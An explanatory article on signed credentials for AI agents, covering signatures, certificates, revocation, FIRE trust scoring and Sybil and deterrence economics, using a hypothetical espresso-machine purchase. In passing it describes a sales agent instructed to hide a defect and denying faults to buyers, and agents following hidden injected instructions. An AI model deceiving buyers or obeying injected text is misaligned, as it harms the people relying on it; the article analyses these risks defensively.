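# Credentials for AI agents: what signed claims about model, developer and operator can establish

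## What an agent credential claims, and how a signature is checked

An AI agent is software built around a language model that takes actions for someone, such as buying, booking or writing to a database. An agent credential is a signed statement about an agent. It may cover the model the agent runs, the organisation that trained the model, the person or company that operates the agent, or the actions the agent is allowed to take. Researchers and standards groups have proposed such credentials because agents now deal with businesses, and with each other, without a person watching every exchange. The signatures use the same kind of cryptography that a web browser uses to check a website, but working out how an agent will behave from the signed facts is much harder than checking a signature.

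Suppose a café owner tells a shopping agent to find a used espresso machine for at most $2,000. The agent finds a listing from a dealer the owner has never done business with. The dealer's sales agent answers the shopping agent's messages and asks for a $500 deposit. Before paying, the shopping agent asks for credentials, and the sales agent sends three. In the first, a business registry states that the dealer is a registered company. In the second, a hosting firm states that the sales agent runs a named version of a model from a named developer. In the third, the dealer states that its agent may accept orders of up to $5,000.

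*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides the vocabulary for such exchanges. It defines a claim as an assertion about a subject and a credential as a set of one or more claims by one issuer. The registry, the hosting firm and the dealer are the issuers here. The seller's agent is the holder, which stores and presents the credentials, and the buyer's agent is the verifier, which security engineers also call the relying party.

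### The parties behind an agent

The buyer's agent exchanges messages with one counterpart, but several parties have shaped the replies. The developer trained the model, setting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The operator, here the dealer, chose that model and wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any task. The operator also connected the tools: a stock database, a delivery calendar and a payment service. On the buyer's side, the operator is the company that runs the shopping service, and the user is the café owner.

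*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) ranks these parties by authority, from highest to lowest: the human user, the operator, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools. In this scheme, the operator selects the models and tools, sets policies, supplies credentials and takes operational responsibility. A user may ask for something the operator forbids. The developer has no layer of its own because the hierarchy is based on who authorised an action, not who trained the model.

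The dealer can change the model behind its sales agent while keeping the agent's name, web address and system prompt, and the café owner's agent sees no difference except perhaps in the replies. A developer can also sell access to one model to thousands of operators, including the honest dealer, a hospital's booking desk and a fraudster with a fake shop. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) therefore distinguishes a model's identity from that of an agent configured on top of it. Two deployments of the same weights share a model-level identity even if they behave differently, and a single configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes. The paper locates most identity-related weaknesses in the configuration. An attacker can slip instructions into the system prompt, steal credentials or abuse the tools while the model stays unchanged.

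A credential is of little use unless the issuer states what it describes. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance, roughly a single chat session, because two sessions with the same system can behave differently when users give different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. The identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance. If the operator replaces the underlying model, the system part should change. A fine-tuned copy, which is a model trained further for a special purpose, should also get a new system identifier, linked to the original.

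Some proposed formats are looser. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) extends a common web login standard with fields for agents. The issuer must fill in the agent's type, the name of its model, its provider and an identifier for the running instance. The model's version is only recommended, so a compliant credential may not tell the café owner's agent which release it is dealing with. The proposal defines the provider as the organisation responsible for "creating, training, deploying, and/or hosting" the agent. That field can therefore hold either the developer or the operator, and a buyer with a complaint needs to know which. There is no field for the system prompt, so every required field can be correct even if the dealer has instructed its agent never to mention the machine's cracked boiler.

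### Hashes and signatures

When the credentials arrive, the buyer's agent must check that the named issuers made them and that nobody has altered them since. It needs two tools for this. The first is a hash function, which takes data of any length and produces a short string of fixed length, the hash. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification for digital signatures, requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a given hash, or two different inputs with the same hash. A hash can therefore stand in for a file of model weights many gigabytes long. Anyone who has the file can recompute the hash, and a change to even one weight will in practice produce a different result.

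The other tool is a pair of keys, which are large numbers with a mathematical link between them. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. For the hosting firm's credential the procedure runs as follows:

1. The hosting firm writes out its statement about the sales agent's model and computes the hash of that text.
2. It combines the hash with its private key to produce a signature, and hands both the statement and the signature to the dealer.
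3. The seller's agent passes them on to the buyer's agent.
4. The buyer's agent computes the hash of the statement for itself, then uses the hosting firm's public key to test whether the signature fits that hash.

Small numbers can illustrate RSA, one of the methods that NIST approves. An RSA public key consists of two numbers, and the private key adds a third. Suppose the public numbers are 33 and 3, the private number is 7, and the hash is 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the buyer's agent raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone had edited the statement so that its hash was 5, the check would fail. Numbers this small provide no security, because anyone who sees that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the private key.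 Real keys use a number of more than 600 digits, and real software also pads the hash before signing it.

All this depends on the signer keeping the private key secret. Anyone who steals a copy can produce signatures that no mathematical test can distinguish from genuine ones.

### Certificates, chains and revocation

The buyer's agent still has to establish whose public key it has. In NIST's example, anybody can generate a valid pair of keys, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States, and the signature will still pass the check. The usual remedy is a certificate, a signed statement that links a public key to its owner's name. A certification authority, an organisation that has checked the owner's identity, signs the certificate.

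That signature needs checking too, so certificates form chains. The hosting firm's certificate may be signed by a regional authority, whose own certificate is signed by a larger one. The buyer's agent follows the chain until it reaches an authority whose public key its software already holds. If it finds no such authority, it has a valid signature but cannot confirm who made it.

Each certificate also has a start date and an end date, and an authority can revoke it early, for instance if its private key is stolen. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) makes authorities responsible for indicating the revocation status of the certificates they issue. An authority may publish a signed list of revoked certificates or answer online queries about individual ones. A relying party that doesn't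 check revocation status will keep accepting a credential after its issuer has revoked it.

Revocation is unusually difficult for agent credentials because the agent they describe can change so easily. Suppose the hosting firm signs a statement that is valid for 90 days, and the dealer switches models on day ten. The signature is still valid and the statement has not expired, but its claim is now false. Somebody has to notice the switch and tell the issuer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers signal material changes to a model and that the organisations deploying it then renew the agent's credentials. Chan and colleagues note, however, that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the system card, its published description of the system.

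An issuer can narrow the gap with credentials that expire quickly. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running software, works this way. Otsuka and colleagues describe how its reference implementation inspects a process before issuing a credential, checking properties such as the user account it runs under and the hash of its packaged software. But if the sales agent calls its model over the internet, the model can change while those properties stay the same, so even frequent checks can miss the change.

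A credential is data that can be copied, so a fraudster who has once received the dealer's credentials could present them as its own. To prevent this, the buyer's agent can send a fresh random number and ask the seller's agent to sign it with the credential's private key, which someone who copied only the credential would not have. Many agents today lack this protection. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes their usual credentials as bearer secrets, which work for whoever holds them, with broad permissions and no barrier to copying. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run agents on shared access keys, which cannot identify the individual agent using them.

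### What a valid signature leaves open

Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before a party can trust an agent's ID. The ID must be unaltered, the claimed author must have written it, it must belong to the agent presenting it, and the receiving party must trust the author. Signatures, certificates and the random-number test address the first three, provided the private keys stay private. Cryptography cannot establish the fourth. Even when all four hold, the author may have made a mistake, so Chan and colleagues treat accuracy as separate from verifiability. The web standard by Sporny and colleagues makes the same distinction. Verification establishes that a credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer, and the verifier must then apply its own rules to decide whether to rely on the claims.

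It therefore matters a great deal who signs. Many agents publish an agent card, a short file that lists the agent's name, skills and operator. Otsuka and colleagues note that operators write these cards themselves and that no third party vouches for the model's origin. A signature on the card proves only that the operator made the claims on it. In the espresso case, the hosting firm is at least a separate party, but it may know only what the dealer told it at sign-up. A permanent identifier does not help either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that decentralised identifiers, a web standard for names that no single platform controls, do not ensure that an agent has remained unmodified since it received its credentials. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software and data it has loaded, is one attempt to replace the operator's word with a measurement.

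### Identity, permission and conduct

Ideally, the café owner's agent could find out who the other agent is, what it is running, what it is allowed to do, and how it will behave.

The registry's credential is evidence of who the dealer is. Security engineers call establishing identity authentication. Surapani and colleagues treat it as necessary but insufficient, since knowing which agent sent a request does not show that the agent may do what it proposes. Deciding what the agent may do is authorisation, and the dealer's own credential is evidence for that decision. For example, an agent with authority to accept orders up to $5,000 can sell a $2,000 machine but may have no authority to promise a refund. When one agent passes work to another, the OIDC-A proposal requires each step to hand over no more permission than the previous party held, so a sub-agent that arranges delivery cannot acquire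 the power to change the price.

An issuer can put each of these matters, and the model's name too, into a signed statement of fact. The statement may be false, but it concerns something already settled when the issuer signed, so an inspector with enough access could check it. A claim that the sales agent will describe the boiler honestly is a prediction. An issuer could sign a prediction too, and OIDC-A has an optional field for an agent's "trust level", but a valid signature on that field shows only that an issuer assigned the level. The buyer still has to judge how well the issuer predicts conduct.

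Language models are harder to predict than ordinary software. Otsuka and colleagues observe that the same weights can give different outputs on the same input, so a credential for what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. An agent that has passed every check may also read a message containing hidden instructions a moment later and follow them. The facts in a credential are still useful as evidence. Chan and colleagues give the example of a system that is unusually vulnerable to attack. A party that knew it was dealing with that system could take precautions or decline to deal with it. A signed test result is similarly useful, but it only records what a model did during the test, and a prediction from it about how the model will handle a sale next week could be wrong.

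Researchers on software agents use "trust" to mean a kind of prediction. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) defines it as the subjective probability with which one agent expects another to perform a particular action, assessed before the first agent can monitor that action and in a setting where the result affects what the first agent does. Computer security had long used the word differently. *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Huynh, 2006) notes that "trusted" usually meant "known to be safe" in that field.

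The difference is who carries the risk. A booking site that admits any registered user with a valid credit card is protecting itself from unauthorised visitors. Huynh and colleagues call this access trust, and certificates suit it. The café owner, by contrast, risks relying on a dealer who takes the deposit and sends a broken machine, or none. Huynh and colleagues judged identity certificates to be no use for that purpose, because they carry no information about reliability. Their verdict fits the dealer's registration well. It fits a claim about the model less clearly, because other operators run the same model and outsiders can test it, so there may be a record of conduct to look up.

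FIRE, Huynh and colleagues' trust model, estimates an agent's conduct from four sources. Interaction trust comes from the evaluator's own past dealings with the agent. Role-based trust comes from rules about relationships, such as a rule that agents with the same owner can rely on each other. Witness reputation comes from reports the evaluator gathers from others who have dealt with the agent. Certified reputation comes from signed ratings by past partners, which the rated agent keeps and presents itself.

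The café owner's agent has never dealt with this dealer and doesn't share an owner with it, and the machine may no longer be on sale by the time the agent finds witnesses. The agent has three credentials to judge the dealer by, none of which is a rating.

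## What trust theory does with certificates and roles

Companies faced much the same problem as the café owner's agent when they began doing business with strangers over the internet. One early solution was to use a stranger's certificates to place them in a category, then apply the company's existing rules for that category.

### From a stranger's certificates to a role

*Access Control Meets Public Key Infrastructure* (Mass, Herzberg and colleagues, 2000) describes the Trust Policy Language, a notation in which the owner of a resource writes rules that assign strangers to roles. A role is a group such as "doctors" or "auditors", and the owner's existing access system determines what each group may do. The software identifies everyone by public key and treats any name in a certificate as one more attribute of the key holder.

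Their main example is a hospital with databases of anonymous medical records for research. It wants cardiologists from anywhere to see the cardiology records and oncologists to see the oncology records, but it has no list of either. Its policy works like this:

1. A hospital joins the group of recognised hospitals if the policy's owner has recommended it with a value above 1.
2. A hospital also joins if at least two recognised hospitals have recommended it with a value above 1, and no recognised hospital has issued a warning about it with a value above 4.
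3. Anyone with a doctor's certificate from a recognised hospital joins the doctors.
4. A doctor whose certificate gives the rank of cardiologist also joins the cardiologists, and the same goes for oncologists.

Suppose the owner has recommended hospitals A and B, and a cardiologist from hospital C, which the owner has never heard of, asks for access. The cardiologist's certificate contains an address where the software can look for certificates about C. The software finds recommendations from A and B there, both with a value of 2. The second rule then admits C, and the fourth admits the cardiologist, who gets access to the cardiology records. C can now help to admit hospital D. The owner can limit such chains by setting a maximum depth. A depth of 3 allows hospitals the owner chose, hospitals chosen by those hospitals, and hospitals chosen by that second group.

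If B later issues a warning about C with a value of 5, C no longer satisfies the second rule and its doctors lose their access. The same warning about A would change nothing, because A qualified under the first rule, which makes no exception for warnings.

Mass and colleagues kept the issuer's statement separate from the resource owner's policy. They objected to SPKI, a rival proposal that put the holder's privileges into the certificate, because an issuer may know nothing about what the owner needs.

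The Trust Policy Language also takes account of certificates that count against an applicant. Earlier policy systems such as PolicyMaker and KeyNote considered only certificates in the applicant's favour. Applicants cannot be relied on to disclose warnings about themselves, so the owner uses the language to list the places to search for them.

IBM implemented the design as a set of Java packages, which Mass (2000) announced on a cryptography mailing list. The software records only whether or not a party holds a role. It can place Hospital C in the group, but it cannot record that C's doctors are usually, but not always, careful with the data.

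### Certificates between software agents

In 2001 Mass and Shehory adapted the scheme for software agents. As Kagal, Finin and Joshi describe it in *Developing Secure Agent Systems Using Delegation Based Trust Management*, an agent that needs a service asks a matchmaker, which is a directory of agents, for a list of candidates and their certificates. It then uses its own policy to assign each candidate to a role. Any agent may issue certificates, and the agent accepts those from an unknown issuer once that issuer can produce enough certificates from others to satisfy the policy. The scheme therefore needs no central authority and no real names. The paper also describes an opposite approach by Wong and Sycara, who wanted certificates to tie each agent to a deployer responsible for its actions.

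The certificates could contain almost anything. One example from Huynh and colleagues is "agent X was developed by IBM", the kind of developer credential people now propose for agents built on language models. Almoaber (2015), in *Bootstrapping Trust Evaluation Using a Trust Certificate Model*, quotes another, in which CityBank certifies that Agent X is a broker for Nasdaq stocks and gives good service. That certificate combines a fact about X's job, which CityBank can check, with an opinion about how well X does it.

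Each role in Mass and Shehory's scheme has a trust level that someone has set in advance. Regret, a reputation model that Sabater and Sierra published in the same year, similarly assigns a stranger a default trust value based on the stranger's part in the deal, such as buyer or seller. The reasoning, according to Almoaber, is that groups can influence how their members behave. Huynh and colleagues object that such defaults help only where someone already knows enough about the market to set them.

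### How FIRE weighs its evidence

FIRE, Huynh and colleagues' model with four sources of trust, keeps the roles but weighs them against records of conduct. It starts from ratings of the form (a, b, c, i, v), in which agent a rates agent b on aspect c of its service after interaction i and gives it a value v from −1 (worst) to +1 (best). If the shopping service's 17th purchase was a machine with a fault that the dealer had denied, the service might record (shopping service, dealer, honesty, purchase 17, −0.8).

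For each source of evidence, FIRE takes a weighted average of the ratings it has found:

T = Σ(ω × v) / Σω

A rating's weight shrinks with age according to ω = e^(−Δt/λ), where Δt is the rating's age and λ sets how slowly the weight falls. A new rating has a weight of 1, and with the default settings the weight halves every five rounds of trading. Regret also gave more weight to newer ratings, but the effect of a one-day gap oddly depended on the day number. Ratings from days 1 and 2 got weights of 1/3 and 2/3, while ratings from days 100 and 101 counted almost equally.

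An average of one rating deserves less confidence than an average of ten, so FIRE also calculates how reliable each average is. Rating reliability depends on the total weight of the ratings, S. The general formula is 1 − e^(−γS), and with the default value of γ it becomes 1 − 0.5^S. One new rating therefore gives a reliability of 0.5, two give 0.75 and three give 0.875. Deviation reliability measures how far the ratings agree:

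1 − ½ × (weighted average distance between the ratings and T)

This equals 1 when all the ratings are the same and falls as they spread out. It never drops below 0.5, because values between −1 and +1 can't lie further than 1 from their mean on average, although Huynh and colleagues describe it as falling towards 0. FIRE multiplies the two figures to get the reliability of the source. A dealer who cheats every second customer therefore keeps at least half the reliability of an equally well documented dealer who treats everyone alike.

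Role-based trust uses rules, while the other three sources use ratings. For interaction trust, the agent looks up its own records, which hold its latest ratings of each partner, up to ten. For witness reputation, it asks two acquaintances, who each either send ratings or name two others who may have some. It continues until it has enough witnesses or the chain of referrals is five steps long. For certified reputation, the seller decides which of its partners' signed ratings to show.

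The last step combines the sources. Each has a coefficient, W, for its general importance. The defaults are 2.0 for interaction trust, 2.0 for role-based trust, 1.0 for witness reputation and 0.5 for certified reputation. FIRE multiplies each coefficient by the source's reliability and uses the products as weights in an average. The reliability of the result is the sum of those products divided by the sum of the four coefficients, which is 5.5 by default.

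Huynh and colleagues set the coefficients by their own judgement of each source. An agent's own records are first-hand. References deserve the least weight because a sensible seller shows only its best ones, which probably overstate its quality.

### Where a credential enters the model

Despite its name, the certified reputation component accepts only ratings, not an agent's credentials. It can't use a registry's statement that the dealer is a company or a hosting firm's statement about a model, because neither contains a value v to include in the average.

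Huynh and colleagues also considered other things a seller might show a buyer, including its identity, a certificate as an "authorised dealer", a performance award and the source of its products. They left all of these to the role rules, reasoning that nobody can infer performance from them without knowing the trade. They also doubted the value of endorsements. An endorsement certifies that its issuer trusts and prefers a service, but it doesn't indicate what performance to expect, and a provider may treat customers differently.

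A role rule also has five parts: (role of a, role of b, c, e, v). If agents a and b have the roles in question, a can expect b to perform at level v on aspect c, and e, between 0 and 1, is the strength of a's belief in the rule. The paper gives these examples:

- (buyer, seller, quality, 0.3, −0.2): an ordinary seller will deliver slightly lower quality than agreed, though the belief is weak.
- (any, government seller, quality, 0.8, 0.0): a government seller will deliver what it agreed to.
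- (any, team-mate, honesty, 1.0, 1.0): an agent with the same owner will be completely honest.

FIRE then treats each applicable rule as a rating weighted by e. When rules conflict, it averages them, and their disagreement lowers the deviation reliability.

A model credential could enter FIRE through a rule such as (buyer, seller running model M, honesty, e, v). The credential's signature shows that the rule applies to this seller, but it has no bearing on e and v, which come from whoever configures the buyer's agent. These numbers can be arbitrary. *FIRE*, a 2004 conference paper by Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, gives the rule about government sellers a strength of 0.9 instead of 0.8, and neither paper bases its figure on data.

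Rules are most useful for newcomers. A car dealer that has just opened has no ratings for FIRE to average. Huynh and colleagues suggest that it join a scheme that vouches for its members, for example by becoming a manufacturer's authorised dealer, so that buyers with a suitable rule can give it some trust. Almoaber's design combines role and rating evidence in one document, with sections for the holder's identity, its roles, and signed ratings from past partners. Each role has an issuer's signature and an expiry date. The evaluator calculates role trust and rating trust separately before combining them.

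### What the simulations tested

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 providers of a single service. Ten were good, 40 ordinary and 45 bad, and five performed at random. Each trust model had its own group of 500 consumers, who could gain or lose up to 10 points in each interaction. Consumers and providers had positions on a sphere, and service got worse for consumers outside a provider's normal range, so two honest consumers could rate the same provider differently.

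One group chose providers at random and did worst throughout. Another used SPORAS, an older model that pools everybody's ratings in one central store. By their tenth interaction, SPORAS users were earning an average of 3.62 points, compared with 5.53 for FIRE users. After ten rounds, SPORAS based each evaluation on an average of 15.55 ratings, compared with 3.28 for FIRE. But SPORAS treated all ratings alike, while FIRE gave extra weight to an agent's own experience, which reflected that agent's location.

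Another experiment measured the effect of signed references by comparing a group that used interaction trust and witness reputation with a group that also used certified reputation.

| Interaction | Without certified reputation | With certified reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | −0.50 | 0.71 |
| 5th | 0.40 | 5.02 |
| 10th | 2.57 | 5.89 |

Consumers who relied on direct experience alone needed more than 100 interactions to do reasonably well, and even then they earned less than users of certified reputation did after five. The simulation also ran about 15 times faster with certified reputation than with witness reputation, because nobody had to search for witnesses.

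Every consumer in this market gave its true rating and was willing to share it, which Huynh and colleagues admit is unrealistic when agents have different owners. A real dealer could ask friends to sign favorable references, or write them itself under other names. Huynh and colleagues left that problem to later work, and it has proved hard to solve. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2025) still uses FIRE as the model it tries to outperform, and its simulations still assume that agents are honest and willing to share their ratings.

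The component tests also left out role-based trust, because its rules depend so heavily on the application. The experiments are therefore good evidence that honest signed ratings help a newcomer choose, but they did not test whether a rule about credentials would help. Yet role-based trust has a default coefficient of 2.0, the same as direct experience and four times that of the references that did so well in the tests. Huynh and colleagues justify this coefficient only by arguing that rules that encode knowledge of the environment should be reliable.

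In another run, every provider had a 2% chance after each round of switching to a completely new pattern of performance, much as a dealer might replace the model behind its sales agent overnight. Users of FIRE still earned around 4 points per interaction, compared with about 6 in runs with milder changes. Huynh and colleagues credit the way FIRE gives ratings less weight as they age, but role rules keep their full weight.

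### A worked example

Suppose the café owner's agent uses FIRE with its default settings to estimate the dealer's honesty. The agent's operator has written a rule, with a strength of 0.8 and an expected value of 0.5, for sellers that run the model named in the hosting firm's credential. The dealer has now found three signed references, all new and with a value of 0.9. The first two rows of this table describe that evidence, and the third describes direct ratings that come in later.

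| Evidence | Trust value | Reliability | Coefficient | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for the credential | 0.5 | 0.43 | 2.0 | 0.85 |
| Three references | 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Three direct ratings | −0.8 | 0.875 | 2.0 | 1.75 |

The reliability of the rule is 1 − 0.5^0.8, or 0.43. Before any purchase, the dealer's overall score is

(0.85 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.9) / (0.85 + 0.44) = 0.64

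The references alone would have given 0.9, so the credential lowers the score. It has nearly twice the weight of the references. Collecting more references would hardly help the dealer, because the final weight of certified reputation can't exceed its coefficient of 0.5. Under the default settings, a single rule with a strength above about 0.42 outweighs all the references a seller could gather.

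The shopping service now buys from the dealer for three other customers. All three machines arrive with faults that the sales agent had denied, so the service records three ratings of −0.8, with a total weight of 3. The dealer's score falls to −0.19. It would have fallen to −0.46 without the credential, so a signed statement about a model removes more than half of the penalty for cheating three times.

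Several credentials would cancel more of the negative evidence, because FIRE adds up the strengths of all the rules that apply as though each were independent. If the operator had written equally strong rules for all three of the dealer's credentials, the score would be −0.05, even though the issuers may all have relied on what the dealer typed into their forms. The same objection applies to Almoaber's model, which assigns more confidence to a provider that holds more roles.

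### Credentials that do not age

Suppose that 20 rounds go by without another purchase or a new reference. The weight of the ratings and references has halved four times, so each counts for a sixteenth of what it did, while the rule still counts in full. The dealer's score has risen from −0.19 to 0.25, though the dealer has done nothing to earn it. Without the credential, the score would have stayed at −0.46.

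The overall reliability FIRE reports for the dealer drops from 0.55 to 0.21, which does indicate less certainty. But it was 0.23 when the dealer was a complete stranger, so an agent that reads only FIRE's two outputs would see little difference between a proven cheat and a newcomer with decent credentials.

Forgetting is fair to a dealer that has reformed, and the credential may still be true. But if the dealer has changed its model since the hosting firm signed, the rule should no longer apply, and nothing in FIRE's formulas reduces its weight. Other designs limit the damage. Almoaber's expiry dates would end a role's influence on a fixed day. In Kagal and colleagues' design, the platform that hosts the agents issues each one a short-lived certificate of its rights. How long the certificate lasts depends on the agent's reputation on that platform, and the agent must register again when it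 expires. Both methods leave an outdated credential at full strength until it lapses.

The operator could also let the rule weaken with age, as ratings do. If its strength halved every five rounds from the date of the credential, the dealer's score after 20 rounds would be about −0.28. An honest dealer would then need a new credential every few rounds to keep the benefit, and somebody would have to check the model each time.

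### Learning the rules from data

The strength of 0.8 and the value of 0.5 had a large effect on these results, and in FIRE a person sets both by hand. Agents can also learn such expectations from experience. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013), in *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, describe agents that learn stereotypes, which are links between the features of past partners and how those partners behaved. An agent then applies these stereotypes to strangers with the same features. Agents can also share their stereotypes and use them to detect bias in the reports they receive.

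The same idea could set the numbers in a credential rule. Suppose the shopping service has records of 40 recent purchases from sellers whose agents ran the named model. It rated 30 of them 0.8 for honesty and the other ten −0.4. The average, 0.5, can serve as v. FIRE's reliability formulas, applied to the same 40 ratings, give 0.78, which can serve as e. The operator's guess was about right, and the service can now recalculate both numbers after every purchase. If sellers with this model begin to cheat more often, the rule will weaken.

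The service would also need the average for sellers that run other models. If that is 0.5 as well, the credential carries no information about honesty, however precisely the service has measured it. If it is lower, the model may still not be the reason. Perhaps the named model is expensive, and the sellers who can afford it are mostly established firms with reputations to protect. A rule based on that pattern would work only until the price fell and other sellers could afford the model.

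Even a reliable average leaves much uncertain about an individual dealer. A quarter of the purchases in this example went badly, and all 40 sellers' agents ran the same model, so the model's name can't distinguish the bad purchases from the good ones. Ratings of the individual dealer could, which is a reason to give them more weight than the rule as they accumulate. FIRE does this only partly, because under its defaults one rule at full strength counts as much as one new direct rating, and the weight of direct experience grows relative to the rule's only while the purchases continue.

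Almoaber points out that learning does not help a new buyer in a new market, because nobody there has the experience needed to form a stereotype. This lack of experience may be less severe for language-model agents, because testers can put a model through thousands of trial sales before it deals with a customer. Testers would need to measure whether conduct in these trials differs enough between models, and whether it carries over to real sales under a dealer's own system prompt.

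A learned rule also assumes that sellers who hold a credential tomorrow will resemble those who held it yesterday. Once buyers start to favor sellers who use a particular model, fraudsters have good reason to rent it.

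## What the theory of incentives says an identity can achieve

A fraudster can rent the same model as an honest dealer but has good reason not to trade under their own name. A credential that names the operator can therefore be useful even if it contains no information about how the agent will behave, because a cheated buyer then knows whom to pursue.

Wong and Sycara (1999), in *Adding Security and Trust to Multi-Agent Systems*, based a security design for software agents on this idea. It is meant to let users trust that an agent acts for the person it names and that it won't misbehave. To establish whom it acts for, the agent proves that it knows a secret that only that person knows. To discourage misbehaviour, the design makes deployers, now usually called operators, liable for what their agents do. An authority issues the certificates that tie each agent to its deployer, and Kagal and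 colleagues note that the deployer goes to this authority to have the agent's keys certified or revoked.

If the café owner's agent pays the $500 deposit and no machine arrives, the certificates lead the owner to the dealer, though nothing in the design estimates beforehand how anyone will behave. The dealer knows in advance that it can be traced, so it has a reason to choose a decent model and write honest instructions. The sales agent owns nothing and pays no damages, so the threat of damages can affect its behaviour only through the dealer's choices.

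### Why an identity has to last

The threat fails if the dealer can come back under another name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a market where anyone can do that. Strangers meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can look up the full history of any name.

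When names are permanent, players can keep nearly everybody honest by refusing to cooperate only with those who misbehaved in the previous round. When new names are free, a player can cheat, collect a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer with a clean record. Players could respond to any cheating by refusing to cooperate with anyone, but then one typing mistake would ruin the whole market.

In a sturdier arrangement, established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it until they have a record of their own. Players who change names become newcomers again, so they lose more than they gain. Friedman and Resnick found the same pattern in real markets, such as eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear but sent goods to established buyers at once.

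The dues fall on honest newcomers too. If newcomers replace a tenth of the players each round, the average payoff is about 0.95 instead of 1. If they replace a fifth, it is 0.89. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. The loss grows with the rate at which new members join, which is a problem for a market in agents because an operator can set one up in minutes.

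They also proposed a remedy, the once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary checks who a person is and signs one pseudonym for that person in each market, without learning which pseudonym it has signed. Other players can then treat a newcomer well, because a cheat can't return under a second identifier. Such a pseudonym is enough to make a dealer fear for its future business but not to support a lawsuit, because a court needs a name and assets.

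### One party posing as many

A dealer with many names can also use them all at once. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur named this tactic and asked whether a computer can tell that two strangers are different parties. Without a trusted authority, the computer can only test the strangers itself or rely on others to vouch for them.

One test is to set each stranger a puzzle that uses up most of an ordinary machine's computing power. An attacker with 50 times that power can pass as 50 parties. If the tester doesn't set all the puzzles at the same moment, the attacker can solve them one after another and pass as any number. Vouching is no safer, because if a newcomer needs two accepted members to vouch for it, two colluding members can admit as many fictitious ones as they like. The hospital policy of Mass and colleagues had such a rule, though its owner could choose the first hospitals and search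 for warnings.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a later proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation formula can withstand such attacks, though some asymmetric ones can. A symmetric formula depends only on the pattern of ratings, so an attacker can reproduce the pattern with invented raters. An asymmetric formula can instead start from parties the evaluator already trusts.

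The attack is now cheap on ERC-8004, a live protocol for listing agents on public blockchains and publishing feedback about them. The protocol stops an agent's owner from rating the agent, but the owner can do so from another account. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the median cost of fabricating a reputation at between 0.25 and 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain. It flags 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as coordinated fakes. Without the flagged reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid feedback. An agent's identity under ERC-8004 is also a token that its owner can transfer, so even a permanent identifier may not stay with the same operator.

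*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to a verified person or organisation, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person or organisation. The issuer must then ensure that nobody gets two identities. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this requires a manual or in-person check in practice, and the issuer must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities. The registry credential in the espresso case doesn't prevent someone from getting two identities, because one person can register several companies.

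### When the threat of a sanction is enough

Suppose that the dealer's identity is real and lasting. A dealer that cares only about money will still cheat if it expects to come out ahead. The threat deters it when

p × s > g

where p is the chance that someone traces the fraud to the dealer and makes it pay, s is the sanction, and g is the gain from cheating.

| Chance of paying, p | Sanction the dealer can pay, s | Expected sanction, p × s | Gain, g | Deterred? |
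|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $5,000 | $500 | $1,000 | No |
| 0.9 | $5,000 | $4,500 | $1,000 | Yes |
| 0.9 | $800 | $720 | $1,000 | No |

An operator credential raises p, the probability that a cheating operator is sanctioned. With a gain of $1,000 and a sanction of $5,000, p has to exceed 0.2 to deter fraud. The credential helps trace the operator, but the buyer also has to notice the fraud and think it worth pursuing, and a court or marketplace has to act. If the credential makes tracing certain but only one in ten cheated buyers complains, p is at most 0.1.

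The condition also depends on the size of the deal. A dealer that would lose an expected $4,500 has no reason to steal a $500 deposit but may well steal one of $50,000. A role rule in FIRE assigns the same expected honesty to both deals, so a rule for "sellers with a verified operator" would need a different value for each price range, and probably for each country's courts.

### Operators who cannot pay

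The dealer with only $800 is judgment-proof: it can't pay in full the damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 will treat liability for $100,000 exactly like liability for $30,000. Neither a larger fine nor a better credential will deter the dealer. Even if every victim traced it and won in court, it would lose $800 and keep a $1,000 gain it had already moved out of reach.

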